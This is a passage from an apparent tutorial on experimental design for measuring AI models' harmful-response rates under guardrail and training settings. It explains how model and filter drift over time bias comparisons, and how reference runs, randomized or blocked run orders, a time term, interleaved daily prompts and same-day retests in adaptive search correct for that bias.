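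| Run order | False main effect from the drift |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 to 4 points, depending on the factor |
| Random | typically 1.2 points |
| Random within two blocks of eight days | typically 0.6 points |
| Random within four blocks of four days | typically 0.3 points |
| Trend-free | none if the drift is steady |

None of these orders directly measures the drift, but the team can do so by repeating one reference setting throughout the experiment. Adding a reference run before the first block of four, between blocks and after the last block increases the total from 16 runs to 21. The five reference runs estimate the daily drift with a standard error of about 0.09 points, so a drift of 0.5 points a day would be clear. The reference setting should have a moderate harmful-response rate, because a downward drift would barely change a rate that is already close to zero. Reference runs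 also can't reveal a change that affects only other settings, such as an update to a filter that the reference setting doesn't use.

Subtracting each day's reference result from the main result is an expensive way to correct for drift. It doubles the number of runs and adds the noise of the reference run to every comparison. Adding a time term to the model is usually better:

y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃C + b₄D + c × day

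Here c is the drift per day. With a random run order, this term removes a steady drift and typically raises the standard errors of the main effects by only about 5% above their values without drift. If the reference runs show a sudden jump, the team can replace the day number with a variable that is 0 before the jump and 1 after it.

Pinning a dated version of the model prevents some changes. But providers retire old versions, and results from a pinned version may be weak evidence about the newer one that customers use. The model's filters can also still change, as can the judge unless the team pins it too. Running an open model on the team's own computers gives more control, but the team must then provide and maintain the hardware.

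For settings that don't require training, such as guardrails, the team can avoid most of the problem without sending more prompts. Each day, it can send 25 prompts to each of the sixteen combinations instead of 400 prompts to one. After sixteen days, each combination has still received 400 prompts, but all the combinations have been tested under the same drift. A change that affects every combination equally then cancels out of every comparison. For training choices, the team can save the trained models and test them together in the same way, which protects against changes in the test but not in the training data or software.

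### Why adaptive search is more exposed

An adaptive search, such as the one Abdulkadir used for guardrails, uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Its later runs cluster at the settings it favours, so those settings are tested mostly on later dates. The team can't randomize the order of the runs, because each choice depends on earlier results.

Suppose a search runs one trial a day for 24 days and a filter has no real effect. The filter is on in six of the first twelve trials. A few lucky results then lead the search to use it in ten of the last twelve. On average, trials with the filter fall on day 14 and trials without it fall on day 9.5. If the harmful-response rate falls by 0.5 points a day, the filter appears to lower it by 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 points. This apparent benefit leads the search to use the filter even more.

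If the rate rises instead, a setting tested on day 2 has an 11-point advantage over one tested on day 24, so the search may keep an early winner and reject better settings tested later. A time term helps less than in a planned experiment because few of the rejected settings have late runs for comparison.

The team can retest the current best setting alongside each new group of candidates, on the same day and with the same prompts, and compare only results from that day. If a third of the 24 trials are repeats, 16 remain for new settings. At the end, the team can test the best few settings and the reference together in random order on fresh prompts, which also corrects for selection bias.
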